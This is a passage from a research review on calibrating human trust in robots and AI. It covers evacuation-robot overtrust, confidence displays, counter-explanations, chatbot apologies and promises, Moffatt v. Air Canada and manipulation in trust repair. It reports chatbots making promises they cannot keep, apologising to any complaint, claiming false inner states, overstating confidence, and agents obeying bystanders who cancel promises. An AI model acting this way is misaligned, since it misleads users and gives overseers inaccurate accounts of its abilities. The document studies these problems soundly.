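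All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it guide badly a few minutes earlier. In the online simulation that Robinette, Howard and Wagner published in 2015, only 24 per cent of participants followed a robot after a detour.

The researchers then tried worse failures on a few more people. In one version, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. According to Bioscience Technology's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), 37 of all 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it and three used the marked exit. Since all 26 in the main experiment followed it, 11 of the other 16 must have followed it too.

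The 13 people who had seen the robot get lost are a small sample for a claim about emergencies. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot, there is a 5 or 6 per cent chance that all 13 would follow it. The 13 also may not have made a mistake, because a robot that takes a wrong turn on the way to a meeting room may still lead people to an exit correctly. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust, because people could see at the time that the robot was wrong. Georgia Tech reports that participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency.

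The researchers suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure" under time pressure. The volunteers may also have followed it because they were in an experiment and had already been asked to follow it once. Innes and Morrison (2020), in *Experimental studies of human–robot interaction*, examined 100 prominent experiments for influences of this kind, such as participants doing what they think the researcher expects. They found several recurring problems that could stop laboratory results from applying elsewhere, though they were criticizing the field, not this experiment in particular.

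Wagner (2021), a co-author of the 2016 paper, also cautions in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that researchers cannot assume that laboratory results show how people react to a real emergency. He mentions another team's simulated evacuation, in which a robot persuaded only about 12 per cent of people to follow it. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, a 2022 paper from the same line of research, still says that people tend to follow the robot whatever mistakes it has made, but acknowledges that many factors remain unexplored.

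*Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar result outside emergencies, from an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which a robot behaved erratically and then made odd requests. People rated the robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, yet they carried out most of its requests, including some that damaged property or leaked information. Lowering the trust people report on a questionnaire may therefore leave their behaviour unchanged.

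The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes Robinette and colleagues' conclusion that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning". Their experiment gives some reason to doubt that indicating a malfunction is enough. Several volunteers saw the robot stop moving and were told by an experimenter that it was broken, but they still followed it afterwards. They may have assumed that someone had repaired it, since it was now lit up and pointing.

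### Lowering trust everywhere, or only where the system fails

De Visser and colleagues' theory includes both repairing trust and dampening it as ways to bring trust to the right level. But a warning can lower trust in everything a system does or only in the tasks it does badly, and the results are very different.

Suppose an apology has made a user more willing to accept the classifier's labels, right or wrong, and a general warning, such as "This program makes mistakes", makes her as cautious as she was before the apology. The warning only undoes the apology's effect, so it helps exactly when the apology did harm, which is when the classifier is often wrong.

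The user of the classifier that does well by day and badly at night makes 86 right decisions in 100 if she accepts every label. If a general warning leads her to ignore the classifier on a random half of the photographs, that number falls to about 80. If a warning about night photographs leads her to ignore it only on those, the number rises to 91.

The same distinction applies to what a company tells people before they start using a product. *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) tested ways of lowering users' expectations of an email assistant that detected meeting requests with 50 per cent accuracy. People who were prepared for its imperfections accepted it more readily. Greater acceptance is useful to a company, but it is calibration only if people also know which of the assistant's results to check.

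### Telling people that an AI is overconfident

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a warning about one specific fault. People judged whether each photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw an AI's answer with its confidence as a percentage, and then answered again. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time in every group, slightly better than the 65 per cent that people achieved alone. Its average confidence was 60, 70 or 80 per cent, depending on the group.

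In the first experiment, none of the 126 participants received a warning. Of the 42 who worked with the overconfident AI, 11 noticed the fault. The 42 accepted more wrong advice than people whose AI stated its confidence accurately, and the advice improved their accuracy less.

In the second experiment, also with 126 people, participants first read a statement about whether their AI's confidence was too high, too low or accurate. During ten practice photographs they learned whether each answer was right, and afterwards they saw how accurate the AI had been overall. They then did 30 more photographs without feedback. This time, 31 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI recognized that it was overconfident.

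| | Overconfident AI, no warning | Overconfident AI, warning and feedback | Accurate confidence, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's predictions (rating) | 5.2 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Wrong advice accepted (misuse rate) | 41% | 32% | 29% |
| Right advice rejected (disuse rate) | 73% | 80% | 73% |
| Gain in accuracy from the advice | 7.2 points | 8.0 points | 12.5 points |

The warning reduced misuse but increased disuse, as people rejected more good advice. The small gain in accuracy was well within chance. The last column is the fair comparison for the warned group, since both groups got feedback on an AI that was right equally often. The warned group trusted the predictions less, although their AI's only fault was the number printed beside each answer.

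The results for the underconfident AI are the clearest sign that the warning's effect spread beyond its target. Users learned that this AI was right more often than its stated confidence implied, which was a reason to rely on it more. But they rated its predictions lower than the unwarned group had (4.4 against 5.0) and rejected its correct advice about as often as before. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge a machine's confidence as they would a coworker's, taking overconfidence for arrogance and underconfidence for a lack of skill.

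The statement's wording may also have caused some of the harm. It explained overconfidence with the example of an AI that claims 90 per cent confidence and is right 70 per cent of the time, a gap of 20 points, but the actual AI's gap was 10. Someone who subtracted 20 points from its average claim of 80 per cent would expect it to be right 60 per cent of the time, which is worse than working alone, and would reasonably ignore it. Subtracting the correct 10 points would give 70 per cent, which would make the AI worth using. The feedback showed people the AI's true accuracy, but only over ten photographs.

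The warning always came with feedback, so either could have caused the change. Li and colleagues also ran the warned and unwarned groups as separate experiments, which weakens the comparison between them because they did not randomly assign participants to the two groups. They did randomly assign participants to the three kinds of AI within each experiment.

### Showing confidence answer by answer

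Showing a confidence figure beside each answer is the most targeted form of trust dampening, because it can lower trust in one answer without affecting the next. If the figures are accurate, users don't need a warning.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, studied how people use such figures. They gave 184 people 20 hard logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. In a pilot study, people working alone got about 26 per cent right. After answering each puzzle, people saw a simulated AI's answer and a label describing the system as highly, moderately or slightly confident. They could then change their own answer. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles.

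On eight puzzles, the confidence label was appropriate because the AI was either right and highly confident or wrong and only slightly confident. People's accuracy on these puzzles rose by 20 points after they saw the advice. On seven puzzles, the label was misleading, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. On the remaining five, the AI was moderately confident.

Everyone used the same system, although the researchers call the conditions "calibrated" and "miscalibrated". Its high and low confidence labels matched whether its answer was right 8 times out of 15, about as often as a coin toss would. Even a properly calibrated system would get some of its confident answers wrong. The experiment shows that people follow confidence labels and benefit when the labels happen to be right, but not that an accurate display would add 20 points. The puzzles also came in the same order for everyone, so those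 with misleading labels may have been harder.

Saying that it was unsure made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers but much more likely to reject its right ones. On the researchers' index of rejecting correct advice, where 1 means that people rejected it as often as they accepted it, low-confidence advice scored 5.96 and high-confidence advice 0.53.

A display can do this kind of targeting only if the system can estimate its own chance of being wrong. A classifier produces a score for each label, though the score may need correcting. Such estimates are harder to get from language models, which Ibrahim and colleagues describe as defaulting to fluent, confident text and being unable to express uncertainty reliably. They mention the lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations that a model had invented. One workaround is to ask the model the same question several times and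 use the share of its answers that agree as the confidence figure. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, did this with ten answers per question and found the figure more accurate than the model's stated confidence.

Fregosi and colleagues cite work by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which an AI that overstated its confidence sometimes improved people's decisions, because people tend to misread probabilities. Li and colleagues found the reverse with their overconfident AI. Exaggerating an AI's confidence could help people who would otherwise ignore good advice, but it also raises trust in wrong answers.

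### Cues that appear when trust is too high

A system could instead prompt its user only when the user trusts it too much. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested this with 116 people who looked for potholes in a road using an online drone simulator. At each point, a person could leave the inspection to the drone or do it by hand. The drone became less reliable in bad weather. If someone kept using the drone when inspecting by hand would have been more accurate, the software classified this as overtrust and showed a cue, a simple prompt to reconsider relying on the drone. The cues made people significantly better at adjusting their trust when they were overtrusting the drone.

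The method targets the moment of failure well, and it avoids asking people how they feel. But the software needs estimates of how reliable the drone is in the current weather and how good the person is by comparison. The experimenters knew the drone's reliability because they had set it. A company that has not noticed some of the ways its system fails cannot trigger a cue at the right time for those failures.

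Srinivasan and Thomason used people's own trust ratings to decide when to intervene. Each participant worked through 30 problems, which were school science questions with two options or, for practising doctors, diagnoses with four options. For each problem, participants answered, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, answered again, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was right 71 per cent of the time in two versions of the experiment and 64 per cent in a third, where it was also overconfident.

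Doctors' trust in the AI had a large effect on whether they accepted its diagnoses. When their trust was high, they accepted 26 per cent of its misdiagnoses, compared with 8 per cent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent otherwise.

Whenever a person's trust was above 8, one version of the AI added what Srinivasan and Thomason call a counter-explanation, a reason why its answer might be wrong. For example, after diagnosing bronchitis, it named another possibility. At these high-trust moments, counter-explanations cut over-reliance by 10 to 23 per cent, depending on the task, and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8 to 20 per cent. Total inappropriate reliance, which adds under-reliance to over-reliance, fell by as much as 36 per cent. Since over-reliance never fell by more than 23 per cent, people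 in at least one task must also have rejected fewer right answers, whereas a general loss of trust would have made them reject more.

Perhaps an objection to a right answer tends to be weak, and reading it reassures people. The counter-explanations came from a language model that had to argue against every option, right or wrong. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether the model's arguments against wrong options were more convincing. Another possibility is that the interventions changed which people reached a trust rating of 9 or 10, so the groups compared at those moments differed. Across all problems where a person and the AI initially disagreed, most of the benefits remained but were smaller.

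A trust rating above 8 also does not always mean overtrust. It probably did here, since the AI did little better than laypeople working alone (67 per cent) and a little worse than the doctors (74 per cent). With an AI that was right 98 per cent of the time, the same rule would interrupt people whose trust was justified. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest comparing trust with the AI's ability instead.

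Outside the laboratory, people do not rate their trust after every answer, and they seldom learn immediately whether an answer was right. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the course of the interaction, such as how often the AI had recently been right. Estimates from the best of their five methods had a correlation of 0.51 with the trust people reported, and none of the methods was good at identifying moments of very high or very low trust. Okamura and Yamada's approach has an advantage here because it uses people's behavior, which software can record without knowing what they think.

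### Making people think first

A counter-explanation gives people something new to consider. Other methods, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions, add no information and only make it harder to accept an answer without thinking.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to reduce over-reliance on AI in an experiment with 199 people. One made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only if they asked. All three included explanations of the AI's suggestions. Taken together, they reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, which people could read or skip.

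Srinivasan and Thomason tested a pause on the science questions. When people's trust was above 8, they saw the AI's answer and then had to wait 10 seconds before making their final decision. Over-reliance fell and accuracy rose. A matching delay for people with low trust didn't help. They saw the message "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the answer appeared. The AI was doing no extra thinking, so this was close to a false repair message.

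A pause can help only if the user knows something that the AI's answer led her to overlook. If the AI labels a photograph of an octopus as a snake, she may look again and see the mistake. But if she doesn't know what a ptarmigan looks like, ten more seconds with a photograph of one won't teach her. She needs to be given a confidence figure or a reason to doubt the label.

### The costs, and who bears them

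Besides causing disuse, dampening slows people down. A clerk who waits 10 seconds on each of 200 photographs loses 33 minutes. If the pause appears only on the 40 taken at night, she loses less than 7 minutes, which is another reason to use it selectively.

Warnings also become less effective when they appear all the time. In the adaptive experiments, people who saw counter-explanations on every question benefited less than those who saw them only when their trust was high. With the overconfident AI, people who always saw them did worse at high-trust moments than people who saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people stop examining a counter-explanation that is always there. People would be right to discount it, since a note that accompanies every answer doesn't show which answers are wrong.

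Buçinca and colleagues found that their methods helped people who enjoy thinking hard the most. Ibrahim and colleagues, citing the same work, report that people who enjoy it less are more likely to over-rely on AI, so the methods do least for the people who need them most.

Users also dislike being slowed down. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. In Fregosi and colleagues' experiment, people rated the usefulness of the AI's advice on a four-point scale, giving it 2.48 when the AI was highly confident and 1.87 when it was only slightly confident. Ratings differed by only 0.12 depending on whether the confidence fitted the answer. A company that chose its display by these ratings would therefore make the system sound confident.

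A company's revenue may push in the same direction. Suppose the company earns $1 for each label the user accepts, and she now accepts all 100, of which 14 are wrong. If a warning about night photographs leads her to accept only the 80 daytime labels, of which four are wrong, she avoids ten errors and the company loses $20. An apology after an error does the opposite, since it brings back labels she had stopped accepting.

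The incentive changes if the company pays for mistakes. At $2 for each wrong label accepted, the warning doesn't reduce its profit. At $5, the company makes $30 without the warning and $60 with it. Srinivasan and Thomason point out that a company selling an assistant to doctors may fear over-reliance more than under-reliance, because it could be liable for the harm. Kocielnik and colleagues' email assistant shows that a company can also profit from lowering expectations at the start, which can keep people from leaving when the assistant makes errors.

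### Repair and dampening after the same failure

None of these experiments gave people a repair message and a dampening message after the same failure. Srinivasan and Thomason came closest, with an experiment in which a single AI added supporting explanations when a person's trust was below 5 and counter-explanations when it was above 8. People made more accurate decisions with this AI than with either kind of explanation alone, on both the science questions and the diagnoses. In a further test with a real language model and 60 people, decisions made when trust was very low or very high were right 67.8 per cent of the time with the adjustments and 58.4 per cent without.

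The choice between the two methods there depended on the person's trust at the time, and low trust need not have followed any particular error. After a failure, one person may need both methods at once. If the classifier mislabels a fox photographed at night, its user may then trust its daytime labels too little while still trusting its night-time labels too much. An apology alone would raise her trust in both kinds of label, while a general warning would lower it in both. She needs to hear that the program fails on night photographs and that its daytime labels are as good as before.

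Li and colleagues' results suggest that the second half of that message will be harder to get across, because people who learned of a fault in the AI's confidence then distrusted its answers. They conclude that once people understand such a fault, their trust in the predictions has to be restored. An experimenter could test this by telling one group where the classifier fails, telling a second group the same thing along with its tested accuracy by day, giving a third only an apology, and telling a fourth nothing. The experimenter would have to count the day and night labels separately.

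## Whether a machine can apologise or promise

Researchers who have a robot say "I'm sorry" usually call the message an apology without asking whether a robot can apologise. The answer affects trust because people who apologise or promise take on an obligation to the listener. If a machine can't take on that obligation, the user needs to know whether anyone else has.

### What a promise requires

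In 1965 the philosopher John Searle set out the conditions for a sincere promise. The speaker must say she will do something that the listener wants and doesn't already take for granted. She must intend to do it, and intend her words to put her under an obligation to do it. Sacramento State's *What is a Speech Act by John Searle* describes an amendment that covers insincere promises, under which the speaker need only intend her words to make her responsible for intending the act. A man who promises to repay a friend's loan but never intends to has still made a promise, and the friend can still demand the money.

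So even if a chatbot has no intentions, it doesn't follow that it can't make promises. The bigger difficulty is the obligation a promise creates, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as voluntary and owed only to the people who received the promise. If a chatbot promises to stop inventing citations and then invents another, its user can't demand anything from it, because it has no money to pay her and no standing to lose.

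Normally, only the person who received a promise can release the promiser from it, and language-model agents handle this badly. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) found that, in a simulated workplace, larger models dropped a promise when anyone directly told them to. Smaller models kept promises that the right person had already released them from, and nearly all the models resumed a promise on a bystander's word. The channels and replies were scripted, so results may differ in real offices, but the agents seem to have treated promises as instructions that anyone could cancel or restore.

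A promiser must also be able to do what she promises. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, tested chatbots on requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." When four small models ran without tools, 37 per cent of their replies contained a promise that nothing in the software could carry out. For a frontier model, the share was about 4 per cent, although that model also did the judging. The automated judging sometimes counted honest refusals as promises, so the true shares may be lower.

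Philosophers disagree about why promises bind. Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, describes one account on which promising is a social practice whose rules people have a duty to follow, and a rival account on which breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints. It is hard to see a chatbot as a wrongdoer on either account. But if the wrong consists in disappointing expectations, the company that offered the chatbot to customers seems a plausible wrongdoer, since it could foresee that they would believe what they read.

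### What an apology requires

Someone who apologizes admits that she did something, that it was wrong and that she is responsible for it. If she denies responsibility ("I did it, but he told me to"), she is making an excuse, and if she claims that the act was right, she is justifying it. "I'm sorry you had a bad day" expresses sympathy and admits nothing.

In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) take their standard from the philosopher Nick Smith, who lists twelve features of what he calls a categorical apology, the weightiest kind. Several concern the account of what happened, in which the apologizer gets the facts right, admits each harm and names the moral principles she broke. Others concern the apologizer herself, who is the person responsible, regrets the act unconditionally, feels sorrow or guilt, and reforms. Smith takes reform to include resisting later temptations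 to do the same thing.

A bank's recorded message to callers on hold, "We apologize for the delay," is at the other extreme. Magnus and colleagues call this a rote apology and remark that playing music instead would make little difference.

Smith treats his list as an ideal. Magnus and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot that falls short of it might still be apologizing, just as most people's imperfect apologies are still apologies. They therefore need further arguments to show that the chatbot is not apologizing at all.

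### The argument that chatbots cannot apologize

Chatbots can produce the words of an apology. Magnus and colleagues began a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by telling it that an earlier answer had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry to hear that, offered to look into the topic and added, "Your trust is important to me." It had no record of the earlier answer and no way to check whether anyone had lost money. When a user asked Google's Gemini why it had assumed that a surgeon was a man, its reply attributed the assumption to "a subconscious bias on my part", although there is no good reason to think that Gemini has a subconscious.

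One of their arguments is that people who apologize do something by speaking, as an umpire does when he calls a player out, and need beliefs about themselves to do it. When someone says "I am angry", listeners conclude that the speaker is angry, but a chatbot writes "I" because its training text is full of people writing "I". This argument depends on unsettled questions about what language models represent. Magnus and colleagues themselves cite Williams and Bayne, who think the models behind advanced chatbots probably have states somewhat like beliefs.

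Magnus and colleagues also make a moral argument, which is stronger. A person who accepts an apology assumes that the apologizer answers for what she does and can decide to act differently. A chatbot tends to apologize whenever a user complains, even if the complaint is baseless. If a colleague did this, we would think he wanted to smooth things over and didn't care whether he had wronged us. Magnus and colleagues add that a chatbot doesn't even want to smooth things over. They also argue that if it does better afterwards, the improvement doesn't come from a change of heart that the apology expressed.

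Perhaps users only pretend that the chatbot is apologizing, and the pretence is useful. The philosopher Fintan Mallory defends a similar view of chatbots' factual statements. When a friend tells you to find Orion's belt and look up from there, the story helps you find the right stars even if neither of you believes in a hunter in the sky. Users can likewise treat a chatbot's output as testimony and then check it against the world. Magnus and colleagues reply that pretending a chatbot is sorry does not direct users to anything in the world, so it only encourages a fantasy about the chatbot.

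That reply holds for the word "sorry", but most apologies contain more than that. In another example from Magnus and colleagues, a chatbot built on Meta's Llama model first gave a user bad excuses for not linking to its sources. It then apologized and wrote that its training data contained no links and that it should not have made its earlier claims about copyright. These are statements about the world that a user could act on if they are true. They also grant that the apology itself would become informative if a chatbot apologized more for graver mistakes and refused to apologize when it had been right.

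Harland and colleagues distinguish three functions of apology, which help to show what an apology can still do without a genuine apologizer. An apology can soothe the injured person, inform her about what happened, and regulate conduct by showing that the offender accepts the rules he broke. Words can soothe her whether a person or a program produces them, and a true explanation is equally informative from either. But a chatbot can't perform the regulating function unless it can accept a rule and answer for breaking it.

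### Who takes the blame

Philosophers have also objected that if a robot apologizes and no person does, people may blame the robot and overlook its developers, who then have less reason to admit their part in the failure or correct it. Apologizing means accepting responsibility, and present robots can't be responsible for what they do. Borenstein, Howard and Wagner warned in 2017 that a child hurt by a robot might trust it again after it apologized and promised to improve, even if it never improved.

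In the first days of 2026, a statement circulated in which Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, "deeply" regretted generating a sexualized image of two young girls and added that xAI was reviewing the incident. According to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026), Grok had generated the statement because a user asked for it, and xAI had said nothing for days. User Mag's *Is anyone going to take accountability* lists news outlets that nevertheless reported that Grok had apologized, and Futurism writes that many of them took Grok to be speaking for xAI.

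When the company did respond, it did not apologise and blamed the users who had prompted Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM* (2026). On 14 January it announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Anyone who relied on the headlines about an apology would have believed that the company had admitted fault when it had not.

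Microsoft handled a similar failure differently in 2016, after users prompted its chatbot Tay into posting hate speech. The company apologized and admitted that it had not tested Tay well enough against that sort of abuse. Tay could not have made that admission, because the fault lay in the company's testing.

Users may not be fooled by a robot's apology and may treat it as they would fiction. People keep a robot's secrets and hesitate to switch off a robot that begs for its life, yet when asked directly, they say that robots have no feelings. But people who deny that robots have feelings may still hold them responsible, because responsibility doesn't depend on feelings alone. Research on how people perceive minds finds that they resist the idea that robots feel but are readier to credit them with self-control and moral judgment.

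Ashktorab and colleagues found more reassuring results. On scales from 1 to 7, their participants gave chatbots 3.77 for abilities such as remembering, planning and telling right from wrong, but only 2.53 for control over and responsibility for their own actions. Asked to explain the second rating, about 31 per cent pointed to the humans behind the chatbot. But these ratings concern chatbots in general, and people may judge differently just after a chatbot has taken the blame for something that happened to them. An experimenter could test this by describing the same costly failure to all participants, varying whether the chatbot, the company or nobody apologizes, and asking who should pay.

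Even if apologies shift blame, some seem harmless. Uchida and colleagues programmed an android, Erica, to apologise when it didn't catch what someone had said. Its makers had done nothing seriously wrong, and the person lost only the time it took to repeat a sentence. People also apologise for things that aren't their fault, and in Japan staff at some agencies apologise on a client's behalf for a fee. On this view, a robot's apology is permissible when the people behind it have done little wrong and the listener is unlikely to hold the robot responsible, as a small child might.

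The comparison with apology agencies is a weak defence, since a client who pays someone else to take the blame is open to the same objection. Erica's case is a better defence, but the harm from one failure does not reliably predict the harm from the next. A robot that mishears a joke in a care home may later mishear the dose of a drug. If its charming apology for the joke makes a nurse more willing to rely on it for the dose, the apology was not harmless, although nobody was at fault when the robot gave it.

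### Speaking for a company

Callers who hear a bank's recorded "We apologize for the delay" know that the bank made the recording and that everyone on hold hears it. The apology carries little weight, but it is clear who is making it. A chatbot could speak for its company in the same way. The company may not feel guilt, but unlike a machine it can investigate, admit fault, pay compensation and change what it does, and a court can hold it to its word.

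A dispute in Canada shows how a company can be held responsible for what its chatbot says. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said travellers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, even if they had already flown. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused because its policy excluded claims made after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that stated the policy correctly.

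An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline also offered a $200 coupon. Moffatt was therefore offered more than most repair messages contain, but was still several hundred dollars out of pocket.

In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. He took the argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers had no reason to check one part of it against another. He ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages plus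 interest and fees, $812.02 in total.

Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, but did not find that the chatbot had made a promise or that the airline had broken one. Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care that its information was accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on that information and lost money. The damages nonetheless equalled the difference between what Moffatt paid and what two bereavement fares would have cost. Apart from interest and fees, this left Moffatt in the same financial position as if the airline had honoured the chatbot's words.

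The decision has limited force as a precedent. It comes from a small-claims tribunal, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it low-level and its analysis of the problem rather superficial. The law firm McMillan notes that the ruling doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as a small step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Since liability was based on a lack of care, a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won.

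The same reasoning would apply most easily to repair messages that state a fact. A user who relied on "We have updated the model" and lost money could argue that the company had misinformed her. A claim based on "I'll do better" would be harder to make, because she would have to show what was false about it and what it cost her. Either way, she would have to pursue the claim, and Moffatt waited 15 months for a decision.

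There is also a limit to what a chatbot can promise on behalf of others. Tang and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that says "A colleague will call you back" but has no way to notify a colleague. The company may be answerable for the statement, but nobody will call. A chatbot can usefully speak for a company only where the company has a process for acting on what the chatbot says.

### Sincere apologies and accurate trust

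Whether an apology is sincere is a separate question from whether the fault has been fixed. Suppose the company behind the animal classifier sends a scripted apology only after a new version has passed a test on night photographs. Nobody feels any remorse, but users are right to go back to accepting every label. Now suppose a rival's founder writes customers a heartfelt letter about an identical classifier, wrongly believing that her engineers have fixed it. A user whom the letter persuades to accept every label will be wrong on half the night photographs. If she only wants good labels, she is better off with the first company.

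An apology can be insincere because nobody behind it feels sorry, as with the scripted one, or because the company would have sent it no matter what state the classifier was in. Only the second kind makes the resulting trust unwarranted.

But accuracy doesn't settle what the user is owed. If the classifier's mistake cost her $130, she is still owed that money after the repair, and perhaps an admission from whoever was careless. The best argument against machine apologies is that they can satisfy a wronged person's wish for recognition without anyone having recognized the wrong. An automated "I feel terrible" can win the company forgiveness without an admission of fault. Even a user whose trust is perfectly calibrated then still lacks that recognition, and may be less inclined to ask for her money.

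The best argument for letting chatbots use the language of apology is that most failures aren't wrongs. When a chatbot misreads a date, the user wants the right date, a reason if there is one, and ordinary politeness. Magnus and colleagues themselves allow that there may be good usability reasons for chatbots to use the language of apology, provided users understand what they are dealing with and who is responsible. That seems right for small errors, but it doesn't justify a chatbot professing guilt, which adds only a false statement about the machine.

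### Systems that might have the missing capacities

Engineering could supply some of what chatbots lack. According to Harland and colleagues, a system that apologises by itself must detect the failure, work out its own part in it, explain the cause and change its behaviour. Magnus and colleagues accept that better chatbots might credibly signal that they will avoid an error, match their expressions of remorse to the harm and stop apologising for correct answers.

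Their remark about a change of heart also seems weaker for an agent that keeps a file of its own instructions. If it finds its error, writes itself a rule and follows the rule next week, the same process produced both the apology and the improvement. One could test for something like Smith's resistance to temptation by pressing the agent for a citation on a subject where none exists and seeing whether it invents one to please the user.

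Supporters of the idea can point out that this is most of what we look for when a person apologises, since we can't observe anyone's guilt directly. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1997 that a machine could in principle be morally responsible if it had beliefs and desires about its own beliefs and desires, though he did not think the machines of the time did. Opponents reply that these abilities make a system more useful without making it accountable. Robert Sparrow has argued that a robot can't be responsible because it can't suffer and so can't be punished.

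The capacities that engineers might be able to build into a system matter more for trust than the disputed ones. Whether the system could also give an injured person what she is owed depends on whether it can feel and be held accountable, and testing its later answers would not reveal either.

### Three ways to word one error

In practice, a designer has to ask what each message would commit somebody to. Suppose a booking chatbot gives Alice her reservation time in the wrong time zone, and she loses a $50 deposit. The company could send any of these messages.

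| Message | Who is committed to what | What Alice can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry. I feel awful about this, and I promise it won't happen again." | Nobody, on the face of it. She can't hold the chatbot to its promise, and the message doesn't mention the company. | Complain to the company, which may reply that it promised nothing. |
| "We apologize for the error." | The company admits that there was an error and undertakes nothing. | Quote the admission when she asks for her money. |
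| "Our assistant gave you the time in the wrong time zone. This was our mistake, and we will refund your $50 by Friday. Until we have fixed the fault, please check the time zone in your confirmation email." | The company admits fault, names the cause and owes her $50 by a date. | Claim the refund, and check the stated cause against her email. |

The message about feeling awful is the warmest and would probably restore the most goodwill in some users, but it gives Alice no reason to expect the right time zone on her next booking. The refund message tells her not to rely on the chatbot's times for now. If the company is being truthful, she can keep using the chatbot for everything else.

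None of the chatbot replies in Ashktorab and colleagues' booking example mentions the company or offers Alice anything beyond the corrected time: "Your booking is for 6:00 PM New York Time." After the Moffatt ruling, a company should check that correction more carefully than the rest of the reply, because Alice will plan her evening around it.

The refund message also does the most damage if false, since Alice may wait until Friday for money that isn't coming. A company shouldn't let a language model write this message freely. The software should add the line about the refund only after the payment system has confirmed the transfer, and the line about the cause only after someone has reproduced the error.

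## Trust repair as manipulation in commercial products

Alice's booking company could win her back with a refund and an explanation of what went wrong, or with a chatbot that claims to feel awful. Both are attempts to keep her as a customer, so whether either is manipulative has to depend on how it influences her, not on the company's motive.

### What counts as manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator covertly steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person makes decisions. Persuasion and coercion are open, because the person can see the argument or the threat.

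The hidden part can be an apology's timing rather than its wording. Suppose the company behind the animal classifier finds that tired users forgive errors more readily, and delays its apologies until eleven at night. Users don't know the reason for the delay, so on this definition even an honest apology can manipulate them.

Michael Klenk (2022) disagrees that manipulation must be hidden in *(Online) manipulation: sometimes hidden, always careless*. A friend who sulks until you cancel your plans is manipulating you, and you can see him doing it. For Klenk, a manipulator wants his influence to work and doesn't care whether it shows the other person good reasons. On this account, a company that tries twenty wordings of an apology and keeps whichever brings back the most users is manipulative, even if it announces what it is doing. On the hidden-influence account, the announcement might mean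 the company isn't manipulating anyone.

*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report from the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, gives a reason to think openness isn't enough. People who know they are talking to a chatbot may still respond to its warmth because they are used to returning kindness.

Both accounts are relevant to four questions about a repair message: whether it is true, whether it bypasses the user's judgement, whose interests her return to the product serves, and whether it would still work if she knew why the company sent it.

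A false update notice is plainly deceptive, but a company can also mislead users with a true one. For example, a company whose classifier fails on night photographs could truthfully announce that it has just bought faster servers, and some users would conclude that it had fixed the labels.

Bypassing someone's judgement isn't always wrong either. An update notice serves a tired clerk who only glances at it well, as long as the company sends it only after a successful test.

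Every company profits when a customer returns, so whether trust repair is manipulative depends on whether the customer benefits too. A message that benefits the user can still deceive her. The evacuation robot's false claim that its exit was closer would have been deceptive even if that exit had been the safe one. *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, a review of 16 experiments by Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, uses a distinction between robots that deceive people for the people's benefit and robots that deceive them for the robot's. The review also holds that a robot is only an instrument of deception and that its developers bear the responsibility.

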